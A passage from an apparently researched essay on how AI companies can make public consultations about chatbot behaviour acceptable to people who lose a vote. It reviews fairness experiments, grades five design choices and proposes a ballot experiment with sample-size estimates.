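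The effects of the interview and the chart did not simply add together. Among people who had given an interview, the chart raised trust by only 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse when they lost, which resembles the frustration effect that Folger found in the 1970s. Or the groups may have differed from the start, since assignment to the interview was not fully random. The researchers recruited the interviewees first and invited them back, then found new people for the other two groups.

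Opinions on the three proposals barely changed, so the chart probably did not work by persuading losers that they were wrong. The Irish experiment on citizens' assemblies could not rule out such persuasion.

The measure of compliance averages five questions, and the chart's effect varied between them. It raised people's willingness to abide by "the specific proposal decisions" by 0.88 points on a seven-point scale, but their willingness to adhere to decisions "even if I disagreed" by only 0.14. Neither change is statistically reliable on its own, but the second question most closely describes a loser's position.

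Each group had 42 to 48 people, so the experiment would usually miss an effect smaller than half a standard deviation. It also cannot show which part of the chart mattered, because the same people saw the spread of opinion, heard the voices and answered questions that prompted reflection. The comparison group learned little more than that a majority had decided, which one participant objected was "not a reason". A company that normally explains its decisions would start from a better position. The decisions were also simulated and did not affect anyone's wages.

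More awkwardly, the researchers chose which interviewees each person saw so that the chart would agree with the result they had fixed in advance. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw a group whose predicted support averaged 41 percent, while opponents saw one averaging 63 percent. This kept the experience consistent, but it means the chart raised people's trust in a misleading picture of public opinion.

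### When AI reads or counts the input

Companies that ask thousands of people for their views will probably use AI to summarise or count the answers. Fulay and colleagues used the model GPT-4.1 to predict from each interview whether the person supported a proposal, and it was right 82 percent of the time.

Suppose 55 percent of people support a rule and a model misreads the views of 18 percent of people. If it misreads supporters and opponents at the same rate, it will report 53 percent support (0.55 × 0.82 + 0.45 × 0.18 = 0.532), and the rule will still pass. If it misreads only supporters, it will report 37 percent, and the rule will fail. Average accuracy is 82 percent in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Participants could dispute where the chart had placed them, which is a sensible safeguard, and some wanted to check the model's summaries against their own transcripts.

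How fair people find the use of AI in public decisions depends on how much of the work is left to humans. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 Americans to rate the fairness of procedures for directing police patrols, admitting pupils to schools and placing refugees. On a scale from 1 to 7, the highest-rated procedure had an official use a computer's prediction but always do a separate analysis (5.20). An official working without a computer scored 4.89, one who usually relied on the computer scored 4.84, and a computer deciding alone scored 4.64.

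People thought the first arrangement was the most accurate, which explains part of its lead. Perceived accuracy did not explain why they disliked the computer deciding alone, so evidence that an AI counts well might not be enough to reassure them. These ratings suggest that staff should read a good share of the submissions themselves instead of approving an AI's summary. But the participants never learned what anyone had decided, so the ratings don't show how people react to losing.

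A German experiment comes closer to collective decisions. In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) asked 1,205 people about choosing sites for wind turbines. In one version a citizens' council proposed the sites, and in the other an AI system proposed them using data that included local acceptance. A public authority made the final decision in both.

People thought citizens had more influence with the council, by 0.23 points on a five-point scale. Yet they rated the two processes almost equally fair (a difference of 0.01), and the study was large enough to make a gap much above 0.1 unlikely. There was also no clear difference on a combined measure of acceptance of the decision, agreement with it and satisfaction. People's attitudes to wind power predicted that measure far better than the procedure did, as the Swedish experiments would suggest.

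AI may still make a difference despite this result. Lünich and colleagues point out that the two versions differed both in the use of AI and in how citizens took part. A drawback of the AI might have cancelled out some advantage, such as an appearance of objectivity.

An average can also hide a split between people who trust AI and people who do not. Those who trusted it rated the AI-supported process more favourably, relative to the council, than those who did not. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) similarly found that telling people AI would run a discussion made them less willing to join and lowered the quality they expected, while people with positive views of AI were more willing. This is a particular problem for a consultation about AI behaviour. If people who distrust AI stay away from a forum that AI runs, the rules will reflect their views less, and they will be more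 likely to lose without having had a say.

The German and American surveys both predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so their averages may be out of date.

### Five design choices and the evidence for them

No choice in the table is graded "strong", because that would require a randomised experiment on a real consultation about AI that measured acceptance among losers. "Moderate" means that experiments on other decisions have tested something close to the choice or its main mechanism.

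| Design choice | Evidence that it raises losers' acceptance |
|---|---|
| Report back to people who lost | Moderate |
| Allow appeal and revision | Moderate for a say in how to carry out the decision, weak for reopening it |
| Leave room for individual settings | Moderate, by inference from the effect of outcomes |
| State in advance how much power participants have | Weak |
| Publish the counting rule | Weak |

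The evidence on reporting back comes mainly from two Swedish experiments about an imaginary school closure. *Det är inte över förrän det är över* ("It's not over until it's over"; de Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson, 2023) summarises both. In the second, 3,704 people imagined that their own child attended the school. They reacted better when the council told parents directly, explained the benefits it expected, such as better teaching, and let parents help decide how to carry out the closure. The measure of their reactions combined acceptance of the process and the decision with trust in the council, and the summary gives no effect sizes.

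These steps helped whether or not the council had consulted parents beforehand. That matters for AI because a company can explain a decision to all its users, even though almost none of them take part in a consultation. It could tell each participant whether it had adopted, postponed or rejected their proposal and why, and publish the same reasons where other users would see them. Participants in the American experiment asked for much the same, including "a sentence or two about why it didn't pass".

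An explanation will not convince every loser. In Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson's experiment on immigration policy, losers were reluctant to believe that politicians had listened at all. A company could make its claim to have listened more believable by quoting the strongest objections in the objectors' own words.

The school experiments also support giving losers a say in how to carry out a decision. After OpenAI refused to allow political messages tailored to individuals, for example, it could have asked the people who wanted them where to draw the line between a tailored message and a general one. They would still have lost on the main question, but they could have made the restriction narrower.

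Reopening the main question is riskier. Several of the American participants wanted to vote again, and one of Leventhal's six rules of fair procedure is that decisions can be corrected. But the Swedish classes that had to repeat a vote were less accepting, probably because they saw that the experimenters had reopened it to change the answer. A company could reduce that suspicion by setting the conditions for reopening in advance, for instance a review after 12 months or whenever a fifth of participants request one.

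Individual settings work differently because they give some losers what they want. If the median effects that Esaiasson and colleagues found carried over to AI, a setting would raise average acceptance more than a better procedure would if it satisfied losers who made up more than about 11 percent of all users (0.039 for the procedure ÷ 0.344 for the outcome = 0.11). Suppose 30 percent of users dislike a default and two thirds of them, or 20 percent of all users, would be content to change it for themselves. The setting would raise average acceptance by 0.20 × 0.344 = 0.069.

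This assumes that people find the setting and that it creates no new losers. Settings are therefore most useful for matters of taste. In moral disputes, such as the one over erotica, a setting can leave opponents worse off by letting other users switch on what they object to.

The reason to tell participants in advance how much power they have is that speaking raises people's hopes. A company could say, for example, that its reviewers will answer every proposal that reaches 60 percent support but may reject any of them. None of the experiments on voice compared people who were given such a statement with people who weren't, so its effect on acceptance is a guess.

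Telling participants that their input is only advisory probably does little harm. The students in the goal-setting experiment welcomed a chance to comment even when they knew it would change nothing. Germann and colleagues expected more damage when politicians overruled an assembly than when voters did, but found no difference. Losers seem to tolerate having their advice rejected, but a company can still avoid disappointing people who would otherwise think their advice was binding.

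Publishing the counting rule has the least evidence behind it as a way to win acceptance. The students in Zurich thought better of one budgeting rule after an explanation and worse of another. The chart in the American experiment made people feel they understood the decisions much better (by 0.77 standard deviations), but it contained far more than a count. A better reason to publish the rule before anyone votes is that it stops the organiser from choosing a rule afterwards to get the winner they want, whether or not the losers would notice.

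### A test of the counting rule

To learn whether losers care how a group counts its votes, researchers need to vary the counting rule while keeping the outcome the same. They therefore need ballots that produce the same winner under several rules. Suppose 100 people rank three ways for a chatbot to respond when asked for a message to persuade one particular voter: write the message, offer a general version, or refuse.

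| People | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | General | Write | Refuse |
| 20 | General | Refuse | Write |
| 20 | Write | General | Refuse |
| 10 | Write | Refuse | General |
| 15 | Refuse | General | Write |
| 10 | Refuse | Write | General |

The general version wins a plurality vote with 45 first choices, against 30 for writing the message and 25 for refusing. It wins a runoff by 60 to 40 after "refuse" drops out. It also wins the Borda count, with 125 points against 95 and 80.

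The researchers would collect the rankings, count them under all three rules, and keep only questions on which the rules gave the same winner. They would then tell each participant about one randomly chosen count, including its totals. Everyone would see the same winner and only true information, so the experiment would not need the invented results that Fulay and colleagues used. Because participants would learn the rule only after voting, it could not affect their rankings. However, the experiment would not show whether announcing a rule in advance helps.

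A fourth group could learn that the company had made the same choice without a vote. This would test whether the choice of rule affects acceptance much less than having a vote at all, as the Swedish results suggest.

The main measure should be a single question about willingness to accept the decision, with separate questions about fairness and trust. Participants can say they accept a decision without meaning it, so the researchers could also give them a small bonus and let them spend part of it to support a repeat vote. Asking again a month later would show whether the first reaction lasts.

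In this example, 55 people lose their first choice. Of these, 35 get their second choice and 20 get their last. Comparing these groups would also give a rough estimate of *s*, the value of getting a second choice, which the studies of two-option decisions could not measure. The estimate is rough because people who rank the general version second may differ in other ways from people who rank it last.

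The number of losers the researchers need depends on how much acceptance varies between people. In the begging experiment by Esaiasson and colleagues, the effect of the procedure had a standard error of 0.018 with 1,001 participants. With two groups of equal size, the standard error is 2*σ* ÷ √1,001, where *σ* is the standard deviation of acceptance after accounting for the procedure and the outcome. Solving for *σ* gives about 0.285 on a scale from 0 to 1.

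To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference *δ* between two groups, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² ÷ *δ*²

| Difference to detect | Similar to | Losers per group | People per group if 55% lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | A referendum instead of experts, in the station experiment | 130 | 240 |
| 0.05 | Half of that | 510 | 930 |
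| 0.024 | A referendum instead of the council, in the begging experiment | 2,200 | 4,000 |

The middle row is a reasonable target for a first study. A study comparing three rules would need about 2,800 people, or a third more to compare every pair and allow for the extra chances of a false positive. The differences could be smaller still, and detecting a difference of 0.015, the Swedish median for changes within one arrangement, would take about 5,700 losers per group.

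These numbers are planning estimates. They assume that responses will vary as much as they did among Swedes who had won or lost on a ban on begging, but responses from people who lose on a chatbot's behaviour may vary more or less. An inexpensive pilot study would measure that variation. The sample size should not be an obstacle for the companies, since Anthropic's 2026 survey of Claude users was far larger.

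Finding little or no difference would also be useful. If 2,200 losers per group are about equally willing to accept a decision under plurality and Borda, a company can choose a voting rule on other grounds, such as how well it protects minorities or resists manipulation.

### Is acceptance the right target?

The chart in the American experiment raised agreement with "I trust the legitimacy of the votes" by 1.47 points on a seven-point scale, but the researchers had decided the results before anyone voted. One participant suspected that the percentages were not real, then heard their own recording in the display and correctly concluded that real people had taken part, although the researchers had chosen which participants to show.

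The researchers had a good scientific reason for doing this. But a company that wanted to launch without controversy could do the same with its own display, and its acceptance figures would be high. The worry that a hearing can pacify people under an unfair process is an old one, but the tool can now also show each loser a different picture of what other people think.

Low acceptance is also easy to misread. People may refuse to accept a rule because it harms them, and a company that blames poor communication could end up improving its explanations when it should be changing the rule.

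A company could use losers' acceptance only to choose between procedures that have already passed other checks, none of which involves asking people how they feel. Outsiders should be able to recount the ballots, confirm that the organisers set the decision rule beforehand, trace which submissions changed the text, and see whom the sample left out. If two procedures pass, the company has good reason to prefer the one that losers find easier to accept.

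The proposed experiment could also test how far to trust acceptance ratings. On a practice question with nothing at stake, the organisers could secretly discard a third of the ballots without changing the winner. Half the participants would see only the result, while the other half would also see a public record from which a careful reader could discover that ballots were missing. The organisers would tell everyone the truth at the end of the session.

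Participants in the online lottery experiment knew that the experimenters had interfered with their vote, but in this test the losers would have to discover the tampering themselves. If they accepted the tampered count as readily as an honest one even with the record in front of them, publishing the data would not be enough, and someone other than the losers would have to check it.
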